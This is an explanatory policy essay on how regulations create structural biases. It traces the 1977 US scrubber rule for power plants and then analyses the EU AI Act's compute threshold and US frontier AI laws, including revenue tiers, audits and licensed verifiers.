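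The rule also changed which coal was cheaper to use. Suppose a year's supply costs $50 million for high-sulphur coal and $60 million for low-sulphur coal, and a scrubber costs $20 million a year. Under the 1971 standard, the utility would buy low-sulphur coal for $60 million, because high-sulphur coal and a scrubber would cost $70 million. Once it has to install a scrubber with either coal, low-sulphur coal costs $80 million in total and high-sulphur coal still costs $70 million. If a simpler scrubber that removes 70% costs $14 million, the total for low-sulphur coal falls to $74 million, so the lower tier narrows the gap but high-sulphur coal is still $4 million cheaper.

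### How eastern mines and environmentalists came to agree

The best-known account of the 1977 rule is Ackerman and Hassler's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), whose subtitle calls the act a "Multibillion-Dollar Bail-Out for High-Sulfur Coal Producers". *Clean Coal/ Dirty Air/ Trading Filth (A)* (2011), an MIT OpenCourseWare teaching case based on a 1980 article by Ackerman and Hassler, follows the rule from its origins.

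Environmental groups came to favour scrubbers while fighting utilities over old plants. Utilities wanted to build taller chimneys, which spread pollution over a wider area without reducing it. A separate dispute concerned regions where the air was already clean. Plants in the Southwest that burned low-sulphur coal could meet the 1971 limit without scrubbers, and Navajo plaintiffs sued unsuccessfully to make the EPA require scrubbers there. In 1976 congressional staff took up the idea of requiring scrubbers to protect clean regions while still allowing development there.

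Eastern coal producers had been trying to weaken pollution standards, but they now supported the most expensive one available, because utilities that had to buy scrubbers would have little reason to bring in western coal. The utilities concentrated on fighting the protection of clean regions instead of opposing the scrubber requirement. In 1977 House staff added a required percentage reduction in emissions to the bill, and Senate staff added conflicting wording. The resulting law was so unclear that the EPA could have set the percentage at zero.

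The EPA's planning staff preferred to lower the limit from 1.2 to 0.55 pounds and let utilities choose how to meet it. In their model, this produced lower nationwide emissions than 90% scrubbing and saved hundreds of millions of dollars. Eastern producers objected because even a scrubber could not bring their dirtiest coal below 0.55 pounds, and utilities joined them because the lower limit would cost more than the old one. The EPA then settled on the two-tier standard.

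This is close to Stigler's account of industries acquiring regulation, except that the eastern coal industry was not the one being regulated and needed environmentalists to make its case respectable. Thomasian confirms the motive, writing that the revised standard was deliberately designed to make high-sulphur coal as attractive to utilities as low-sulphur coal.

### What the percentage rule cost

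Smith and Randle's *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981) replied to Ackerman and Hassler's article. Smith and Randle wrote in a private capacity, though one worked for the EPA and the other had recently left it. They complained that the article mostly attacked the EPA's 1978 proposal, which would have required every plant to remove 90% of the sulphur, and gave little attention to the standard the agency adopted. The EPA projected that the adopted standard would cut national sulphur emissions in 1995 by 14% compared with the 1971 rule, with reductions in every region.

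This is a fair criticism of the article's claim that the rule would make the air worse in some populous areas. But the projected improvement in the Midwest was only 3%, and it depended on cheap dry scrubbers, which no American plant was yet operating in early 1979. The 1971 limit is also too weak to serve as the baseline for judging structural bias, but Thomasian's projections for 2000 include a better one:

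| Policy | Sulphur dioxide from utilities | Annual cost of pollution control | Western coal shipped east |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 limit | 22.8 million tons | $9.8 billion | 151 million tons |
| 1979 percentage rule | 21.0 million tons | $14.1 billion | 127 million tons |
| Trading between old and new plants | 21.0 million tons | $10.8 billion | 149 million tons |

Under the trading option, a new plant could pay an old one to cut its emissions instead of making the whole cut itself. Total emissions would be the same as under the percentage rule, but each extra ton removed would cost $550 instead of $2,411. The advantage to eastern mines therefore meets the definition of a structural bias, if these projections are roughly right. However, trading would change where sulphur is emitted, and sulphur does more harm in some places than in others.

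Eastern mines gained little for all this money. The rule was expected to keep 24 million tons of western coal out of eastern markets in a year when the country would produce 1.9 billion tons. Western coal was cheaper to mine, and Thomasian expected the West to produce 66% of the nation's coal by 2000 despite the rule.

Congress introduced a national trading programme for sulphur in 1990. According to Legal Planet's *Taking A Data-Driven Tour of Air Pollution Law* (2022), the programme cut emissions for less than conventional regulation would have cost, but saved less than expected, partly because some utilities still bought scrubbers when cleaner coal would have been cheaper.

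### When to prescribe a method

Ackerman and Hassler's broader complaint was that Congress should have prescribed ends rather than means (reviewed in Brady 1982, *Clean Coal/Dirty Air, Bruce A. Ackerman and William T. Hassler*). A rule that prescribes a method favours those who sell it and those whose products need it, and shuts out alternatives. Washing coal before burning it removes 20–40% of the sulphur, but a utility could not meet the required percentage by washing alone. *Clean Air and the Politics of Coal*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that rules based on the best available equipment give firms no reason to do better than required.

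Smith and Randle made a good practical argument for scrubbers. A utility that relies on low-sulphur coal can save money by secretly burning cheaper coal, whereas one that has already paid for a scrubber has less to gain from cheating. They also disputed the savings from washing coal, estimating that it often cost about as much as scrubbing per ton of sulphur dioxide removed.

The 1979 standard already required monitors that sampled the exhaust every 15 minutes. Regulators could have used them to enforce a limit on emissions, whatever coal the plant burned. Requiring a particular method was therefore harder to defend than it would have been if nobody could measure the result.

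### Whether an expiry date would have been enough

Supporters of grandfathering point out that owners had already spent their money. Designers of older plants had often given little thought to pollution control, so adding a scrubber later cost more, about 30% more at large plants according to estimates that Smith and Randle used. The owners had also obeyed the law as it stood. *What's Old Is New* (Hsu, 2006) describes the argument that democratic governments do not change the rules in the middle of the game, though Hsu himself thinks grandfathering invites firms to seek special privileges. Exempting old plants also made the bill easier to pass, since their owners had less reason to fight it.

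These are good reasons to give owners time, but not to exempt a plant for as long as they can keep it running. If the exemption had ended when a plant reached 30, or after a few years' notice for plants already close to that age, owners could have run their exempt plants for roughly as long as Congress expected. In the earlier example, the owner would replace the plant after 10 years if the exemption ended then, just as they would with no rule. A distant deadline would also have placed little burden on owners at the time, so it would not necessarily have stopped the bill from passing.

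The Heritage Foundation's *Why the New Source Review Program Needs Reform* proposed a similar change, an overall emissions cap that would apply after a fixed time instead of when an owner modifies a plant. Owners could then repair and improve a plant without losing anything by it. The EU's AI Act also uses a date, giving older AI models longer to comply.

An expiry date works only if owners believe the exemption will end. A utility that expected its exemption to become permanent, as small companies' relief from the auditor's report did, would have kept its old plants. A long exemption is also hard to justify where the harm in the meantime is severe, and it may be better to compensate owners directly. The 1990 trading programme came close to doing this by giving existing plants free emission permits based on the fuel they burned in 1985–1987. Owners kept receiving the permits after a plant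 closed, so they did not need to keep it open to benefit.

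## The EU AI Act's computation threshold

The European Union's AI Act bases its strictest duties for models mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 operations for every company. The Act relies on this input because nobody can measure a model's danger as directly as the sulphur from a power plant's chimney, which the Clean Air Act limited.

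### Two tiers of duties

The threshold concerns general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. Under European Commission guidelines, a model normally belongs in this category if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider of such a model must:

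- document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Some models also pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. A model falls into this second tier if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets this condition. Providers of models in this tier must also assess and reduce the risks, test for dangerous capabilities, protect the models from cyberattack and report serious incidents.

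The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider can argue that its model is an exception because it poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply unless the Commission accepts the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The burden of making the case about systemic risk therefore shifts from the Commission to the provider once a model crosses 10^25.

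Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from some of the basic duties. They lose this exemption if they charge for the model, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, and models with systemic risk never qualify.

Many companies adapt an existing model instead of training their own. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that such a company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, its duties normally cover only the modification. But the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that a company that modifies a systemic-risk model to this extent takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

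### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

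6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that Austria's regulator RTR reached the same figure, which puts the model at almost four times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 6.6 × 10^24 operations and stay below it.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines also describe how to estimate computation from hardware use. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The total is about 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

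### Why lawmakers chose computation

A developer has to book the chips before training starts, so it can usually tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, whereas it can't test the model's capabilities until the model exists. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, add that training compute is correlated with capability and risk and is easier to quantify than other inputs, and they describe it as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call it the most concrete of the Act's several criteria.

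The threshold also spares most small firms. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, then 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. Heim and Koessler counted only one model available in the EU that had officially crossed the threshold by July 2024, although outside estimates suggested a few more. A threshold based on staff numbers, like the French one, would be a worse guide to risk, because a company with 40 employees and rich investors can train a very capable model and most companies with 50,000 employees never do.

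### A fixed number when computation gets cheaper

The cost of reaching 10^25 operations will fall from $14 million. If each dollar bought 1.65 times as much computation every year, the rate of chip improvement in one forecast used by Kumar and Manning, the cost would be about $3 million in three years. Suppose the added duties cost $3 million per model. They would add about a fifth to the cost of training a model at the threshold at first, but would double it three years later. For a company spending $500 million on its newest model, they would add less than 1%. The largest developers would therefore gain an advantage over smaller ones whose models had originally fallen below the threshold.

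Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed the threshold. They projected the total computation available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that 30–40% of it would go to training models for release. They then divided this amount among models of different sizes in the proportions seen in 2017–2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The last two columns of the table show new models in each year, and the first is the difference between successive median totals.

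| Year | Total above 10^25 by year end, median (90% range) | New models above 10^25 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 22 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 32 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 40 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 48 | 15 |

The rise had already begun when Kumar and Manning wrote. In April 2025 the research group Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10^25. Kumar and Manning's method gave ranges for 2020–2023 that included every actual count, but this is a weak test because they built the method using data from the same years.

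The forecast counts models rather than companies, so it can't show how many small developers the threshold will affect. A few large companies could release most of the 165 models. The count also includes models that nobody sells in the EU, but leaves out modified versions that might fall under the Act. Some of the growth in the number of models has been measured, but the burden on smaller developers is still a prediction.

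Even if the prediction is right, the burden may be justified. A model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous when better models exist. If 10^25 operations are enough to make a model dangerous, the Act should cover every model trained with that much computation. But the Act defines the capabilities it regulates by comparison with the most advanced models. A fixed threshold will eventually cover models that fall far short of that standard, and the resulting advantage for the largest developers would be a structural bias.

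Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The threshold in the official text was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, although the median forecast implied that the number of models had at least doubled by then since the end of 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically. An amendment also takes at least a few months, because the European Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object. Until then, a developer can argue that its model is an exception, but preparing the argument costs money too.

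Raising the threshold to 10^26, as some have recommended, would cut the median forecast for the end of 2028 from 165 models to 81, but the number of models would still keep growing. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute would cover about 15 new models every year. Developers would need to know the threshold in advance, so Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could fix it for three months at a time. But one very large new model could raise the threshold enough to exempt many others, even though they had become no less dangerous. The Commission could avoid this by testing those models before raising the threshold.

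### Models that gain ability in other ways

A developer can also make a model more capable without much training compute. In distillation, a small "student" model is trained on text generated by a stronger "teacher" model. Suppose the teacher is the 405-billion-parameter Llama model and it generates a trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes about 8 × 10^23 operations. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on five trillion tokens, including the teacher's trillion, takes another 9 × 10^23. The total is about a sixth of the threshold, although training the teacher took 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

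*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes the passage of the Act that explains which computation counts towards the threshold. The passage covers methods of improving a model before deployment, such as pre-training (the main stage of training), producing synthetic data and fine-tuning. The student's developer would therefore have to count the computation the teacher used to write the text, but the passage does not mention the computation used to train the teacher. It also does not cover computation after deployment, although many models give better answers when they compute for longer.

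Developers who can learn from someone else's model gain from this, and many of them are smaller than the company that trained it. This bias would therefore often disadvantage the largest developers, though they can also distil their own models. The evidence so far is about what developers could do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation and fine-tuning among the ways around a threshold, but does not count the models that have avoided one.

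The one-third rule creates a larger gap. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify the Llama model, just under a third of the original's training compute, and it would normally have no provider duties. If it used the same amount to train a new model, it would be above the threshold and have all of them. A Commission spokesperson, in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, defended the rule as a way to spare businesses that make small modifications. That is sensible for a bank adapting a chatbot, but a modification this large is not small. Since the risk comes from the finished model, the difference in treatment looks like a structural bias in favour of companies that build on others' work. The Commission could remove it by also applying the duties to any modification that itself uses more than 10^25 operations.

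The Commission can deal with individual cases. The one-third figure is only an indicative criterion, and the Commission can designate models on grounds other than training compute. The Future of Life Institute lists these as including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and whether the model handles images as well as text. But finding and testing these models takes staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026.

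### Models already on the market

According to the European Commission, the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that launched a model in July 2025 therefore has two years, while a newcomer that launched one a month later had to comply immediately. Established developers gain the most because they had the most models already on the market.

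This advantage is probably much smaller than the one old American power plants had, because it has an end date and a two-year-old AI model is usually far behind its competitors, whereas a 40-year-old power plant can still sell electricity. No measured effect confirms or contradicts this, and the advantage could last longer than it seems. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says that the original provider's later changes to a model do not make it a new model. An established developer could therefore try to claim the extra time for a much-improved version of an old model. The deadline would still apply in August 2027, and the Commission could reduce the incentive by ending the extra time whenever a provider makes a major update.

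The Act treats older high-risk systems more generously. These systems, which are separate from the general-purpose models, are used for sensitive purposes such as choosing whom to hire. A system on the market before the rules start is exempt indefinitely unless its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) quotes a member of the European Parliament who warned that this encourages companies to launch their riskiest systems early. Like the American exemption for old power plants, this one also gives owners a reason to avoid major changes.

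### Who wrote the code of practice

The Act describes providers' duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice adds the detail. A company that signs the code can use it as a recognised way to show compliance, but any other company must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. If the code describes what large developers already do, they will have little to change, while a newcomer may have to set up new procedures or defend different ones.

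Independent experts prepared the code through a process involving nearly 1,000 stakeholders, including companies, academics, civil society groups and national governments, according to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*. CircleID also describes a 2026 study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, who argue that large technology companies have become "co-stewards" of the rules. These companies supply much of the expertise and infrastructure on which the rules depend. The code's signatories now have a task force, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, to discuss how to apply it.

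The study interprets the Act, the code and an earlier set of ethics guidelines, so it does not measure how much any company changed the text. According to campaign groups' figures reported by Soares, 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. The imbalance is large, but the figures do not separate out meetings about drafting the code, and "business" includes small firms. A better test would compare successive drafts with what each group had asked for.

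*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among the code's signatories. But Meta refused to sign, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security, so the code did not suit every large company. It can also help small developers, which would otherwise have to pay lawyers and engineers to devise their own way of complying.

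The Act requires the Commission and a board of national representatives to monitor whether the code achieves its aims. Since July 2026 the Commission has also had to publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate. The assessment may expose duties that are too weak, but it would not necessarily show that the duties suit some companies better than others. Comparing compliance costs for small and large developers would help show this.

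### Relief for smaller companies in 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extend several concessions for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm. These companies can use a simpler form to document high-risk systems and can scale their quality-control procedures to their size. Their maximum fines also fall. For most breaches the limit is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small mid-caps it is now whichever is lower. If a small mid-cap had a turnover of €100 million, its maximum fine would therefore be €3 million instead of €15 million.

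Almost none of this helps a small company that trains a general-purpose model. The amendments did not change the 10^25 threshold or the duties above it, and the lower cap on fines does not apply to providers of these models. As under the GDPR, the maximum fine is therefore largest relative to turnover for small firms, and a developer with a turnover of €20 million could in theory owe €15 million. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a small developer is unlikely to pay the maximum. But the risk could still discourage investors, and applying the lower of the two caps to small developers would reduce that risk without relaxing any safety duty.

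### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require a provider to reduce risks, impose fines and have a model withdrawn. The Commission says it prefers to discuss technical problems with providers first and will use these powers if discussion is not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set covered safety and security and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training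 data or taken part in the informal discussions. This second set concerned basic duties, which apply both above and below the 10^25 threshold. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents.

These actions show that the Commission is paying attention to the largest developers, but they do not show what compliance costs firms of different sizes. They also leave the strictest duties dependent on the computation that providers declare. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders that points this out and asks the EU to build the capacity to check the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical system for checking them. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 operations and declared 0.9 × 10^25 could avoid the added duties, much as some French employers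 avoided theirs by declaring 49 workers. The Commission can already request documents from providers, so it could start by comparing declared figures with records of how many chips a developer used and for how long.

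## Revenue tiers and licensed verifiers in US frontier AI law

The EU AI Act assigns its strictest duties for models mainly by training compute. US frontier AI laws also use a compute threshold but reserve most duties for companies with high revenue. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws are a de facto national standard because developers of the most advanced models operate nationwide.

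Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill has three tiers of duties, and its top tier goes further than any of the state laws.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | Federal bill, FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company size at which the main duties begin | Revenue over $500 million a year | Revenue over $500 million a year | Revenue over $500 million a year | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending |
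| Published plan for managing catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | From 2028 | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 | Yes |
| Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier | No | No | No | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Not law |

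Illinois goes beyond the other two states by requiring a yearly audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It borrowed many of its other core duties from those states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

California's law and the federal bill both start at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. At the chip rental price in the earlier example, that much computation costs about $140 million. A developer above this threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the authorities about serious incidents, whatever its revenue.

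Under the federal bill, the auditor checks whether a company follows the safety plan it wrote, so a company with a weak plan can pass. The verifier judges whether the plan itself is good enough, and must also consider models that the company uses only internally.

### Which companies the tiers miss

The state laws and the federal bill would often pick out different companies. Here are four imaginary developers, each with a model above 10^26 operations and steady revenue for three years:

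| Revenue per year | AI spending over 36 months | Plan under state laws | Plan and audit under federal bill | Verifier under federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1.5 billion | No | Yes | No |
| $600 million | $800 million | Yes | No | No |
| $2 billion | $12 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| None | $12 billion | No | No | No |

The last row is the most troubling. A laboratory that spends $12 billion on its models and sells nothing would escape the plan, the audit and the verifier under all four measures, yet it could still lose control of its models or have them stolen. The revenue test therefore favours developers that rely on investors' money over developers that sell a product. This advantage is a structural bias because preventing catastrophes does not require it. Congress could remove it by dropping the revenue test and keeping the spending test, which would still exempt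 small companies because hardly any spend $1 billion on AI.

Trahan's office said the federal bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of all three states (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bill displaced those laws, the second developer, with revenue of $600 million a year and modest AI spending, would no longer have to publish a safety plan.

The FRONTIER Act counts the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, which is meant to stop a large company from putting its models in a subsidiary with no sales. But it defines an affiliate as a company that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns its AI subsidiary directly. It looks like a drafting mistake, and adding "directly or" before that phrase would fix it.

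The government could also raise the bill's thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. An official in the Commerce Department would review them at least every two years. Raising the thresholds could prevent them from covering more and more ordinary models as computation gets cheaper. It would not help with models that become dangerous with fewer than 10^26 operations because training methods have improved. The European Commission can designate such a model individually, whereas under the American bill Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

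### Whether the tiers protect incumbents

Obernolte says the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" (quoted in Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). On its face, this puts the largest developers at a disadvantage. If a verifier costs $20 million a year, only companies in the top tier pay it, and their smaller rivals get a cost advantage.

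Critics reply that a successful start-up does not stay small for long. If revenue triples every year, the time it takes to grow from $100 million to $500 million is:

t = ln(500 / 100) / ln(3) ≈ 1.46 years, or about 18 months

In practice, the company has longer, because California looks at revenue in the previous calendar year. If the start-up earned $100 million in 2026, it would earn $300 million in 2027 and $900 million in 2028, so the main duties would apply from January 2029. The federal top tier would take longer to reach. If the start-up's revenue had also been tripling each year before 2026, its total for the latest 36 months would pass $5 billion about 39 months after the end of 2026. It would also need to have spent $10 billion on AI.

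By then, the company can probably afford the duties. If the plan and the audit together cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue at $500 million, which is unlikely to stop a company that is tripling its sales. The company also has little reason to hold its revenue at $499 million. French employers had a stronger reason to stop at 49 workers if, as Garicano and colleagues estimated, the duties made every worker more expensive.

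Nobody has measured the costs yet, and Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. If an audit turned out to cost $50 million, the objection would be much stronger.

The fines are harder to defend. Under the federal bill, a developer of any size that breaks the transparency and reporting rules can owe up to $1 million a day. That is 0.7% of a day's revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, but 22 days' revenue for one that has just entered the middle tier, with revenue of $50 million over three years. A court would rarely impose the maximum on a small company, but investors may still worry about it. A cap tied to revenue or AI spending would deter large companies more while frightening small ones less.

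### Duties that spread through contracts

A small developer could also face the duties without reaching any threshold. Airia (2026), a software vendor, expects SB 315's requirements to "flow downstream through contracts and procurement". A bank that buys an audited model from one supplier may start to ask every supplier for an audit. If an audit costs $2 million, a supplier with $10 million in revenue would have to spend a fifth of that revenue or lose the sale.

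This is plausible, since websites may have dropped small suppliers for a similar reason under the GDPR. But Airia has a reason to predict it, because it argues in the same piece that organisations need systems that produce audit-ready documents automatically. Responsibility is also shared under the GDPR, whereas the Illinois audit duty falls on the developer, so a bank that asked a small supplier for the same audit would be doing so by choice.

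The risk is clearest in public procurement, where an agency can use one standard contract for years. To avoid this, a state could tell its agencies not to demand a frontier audit from suppliers below the threshold. Agencies could still ask for evidence that suits the product, such as a security test.

### Regulating companies instead of models

The federal bill's spending test resembles a proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They proposed regulating companies rather than individual models, with coverage based on a company's own characteristics, such as how much it spends on AI research and development.

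Their main reason is that many of the risks arise from how a company works. For example, it may protect its models poorly against theft, or give an unreleased model too much freedom inside its own network. A rule that begins when a particular model is released can miss both. A company-wide rule is also harder to avoid through distillation, because it covers a developer that spends billions on AI even if its newest model is small.

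Applying duties to a whole company instead of to each model saves the largest developers the most money. If a safety plan costs $10 million a year and the law requires one for each model, a developer with ten models pays $100 million and a developer with one pays $10 million. If one plan covers the whole company, both pay $10 million, which is $1 million per model for the first and $10 million for the second. This isn't necessarily a bias, because ten nearly identical plans would protect nobody better than one. But it makes the size of the exemption matter more than it would under a model-based rule.

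A spending threshold also misses a small company with one dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works best while the most capable models are too expensive for small companies to build. If someone could copy a dangerous capability for $5 million, a law that covered only companies spending $1 billion would exempt them regardless of the risk. A sensible compromise would put the costly, permanent duties on companies and still let regulators require tests of any model that shows dangerous capabilities.

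Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed much heavier regulation. Her framework for a National AI Charter Act, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), would require AI companies to get a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Companies valued at $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval.

A company can reach that valuation with hardly any revenue. It would then need a political decision from a body that often fails to pass its own budget on time, while the largest companies could afford years of lobbying. But the framework would also stop a chartered company from owning both the computing infrastructure and the AI systems that run on it. Several of the largest technology companies own both, so this restriction would hurt them, even though the framework could also shield them from newcomers.

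### Asking for permission

Jayapal's charter revives the idea of licensing AI development, which was popular in 2023. In May of that year, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should set safety standards, license AI development above a certain level of capability, and be able to take licences away. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for an independent body that would license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Neither proposal became law. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research group, accused large companies of using fear of AI to win rules that would shut out competitors. By 2025, Altman had turned against requiring approval before release.

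The critics had a point, because a slow licensing process can favour incumbents even if the regulator never refuses anyone. Developers cannot sell a model until the regulator approves it. While they wait, an established company still earns money from its previous model, but a newcomer has nothing to sell. If the law instead let developers release a model before it was assessed, the newcomer could start earning at once, but the public would bear more risk until the assessment was complete.

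In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a middle option. An industry-funded standards body would set the test and have up to 30 days to review a model before its release.

The 30-day limit makes this review much safer for newcomers than a licensing process with no deadline. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and has $100 million in the bank would spend a fifth of its money during the review, a serious loss but one it could survive. The consequences of failing matter more. If the reviewing body could block the release until it was satisfied, the time limit would protect only developers that pass. A developer that failed would need written reasons, a date for a second review and someone outside the industry to hear its appeal.

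Industry funding creates a second problem. If the largest companies pay most of the budget, they will probably want the most say over the tests, and a newcomer would then face a standard its competitors had helped write. Collecting the money as a compulsory fee and letting a public body appoint most of the board would keep the funding but weaken the companies' influence.

Others in Congress want the government to do the reviewing. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks third-party audits alone are not enough and favours mandatory government review of the most advanced models. Taxes or a fee could fund a public reviewer, which would not need to please clients but would need enough staff.

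### Licensed verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license private "independent verification organizations", and each developer in the top tier would have to hire one. The Act does not require permission to release a model. The verifier would report to the developer and the department at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't ask it to soften its findings before the government saw them.

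If the verifier reported problems, the developer would have 14 days to tell it what it will do about them, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must send the department a summary with the verifier's opinion attached. The model can stay on the market throughout. Only the Secretary of Commerce can suspend it, and only if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days and a final one lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew a final order only after making a new finding.

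This protects developers from indefinite refusal, but if the verifier finds a serious weakness that is not an immediate threat, nobody in the government can order the developer to fix it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted licensed verification for years, made closing this gap its priority for amending the bill.

### How a verifier would enter the market

A new verifier would submit a plan to the Commerce Department explaining its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. The bill does not require applicants to have national recognition already, as the old system for credit rating agencies did. It also sets no deadline for a decision, and a 90-day limit like the one in the 2006 law on rating agencies would be useful.

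The main worry is that licensed verifiers could be scarce. Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter, compares the scheme to bridge inspections in which only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months. The newsletter concedes that the tiers spare small laboratories at first, but objects to the verifiers' power over any laboratory that reaches the top tier.

One of the bill's timing rules would make a shortage of verifiers worse. Once one verifier has room for a client, every developer already in the top tier has a year to hire a verifier, even if that verifier can serve only one of them. A developer that enters the tier later has 90 days from the day it qualifies. If the verifiers are busy with established clients, the newcomer could owe up to $1 million a day for failing to hire one. Starting each developer's hiring period only when a verifier has offered to take it on would remove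 this disadvantage without exempting anybody.

The bill requires GAO to report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity, their independence and any barriers to entry. The reports could reveal a shortage early, but GAO can only make recommendations. It would help if developers automatically got more time whenever GAO found too little capacity.

Few developers are large enough for the top tier, so each verifier would depend heavily on each client. If three verifiers split six developers of similar size evenly, each verifier would have two clients and get half of its revenue from each. A rule like the 10% limit on the share of revenue a rating agency can get from one client would be impossible to meet. Developers would also choose their own verifiers, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient.

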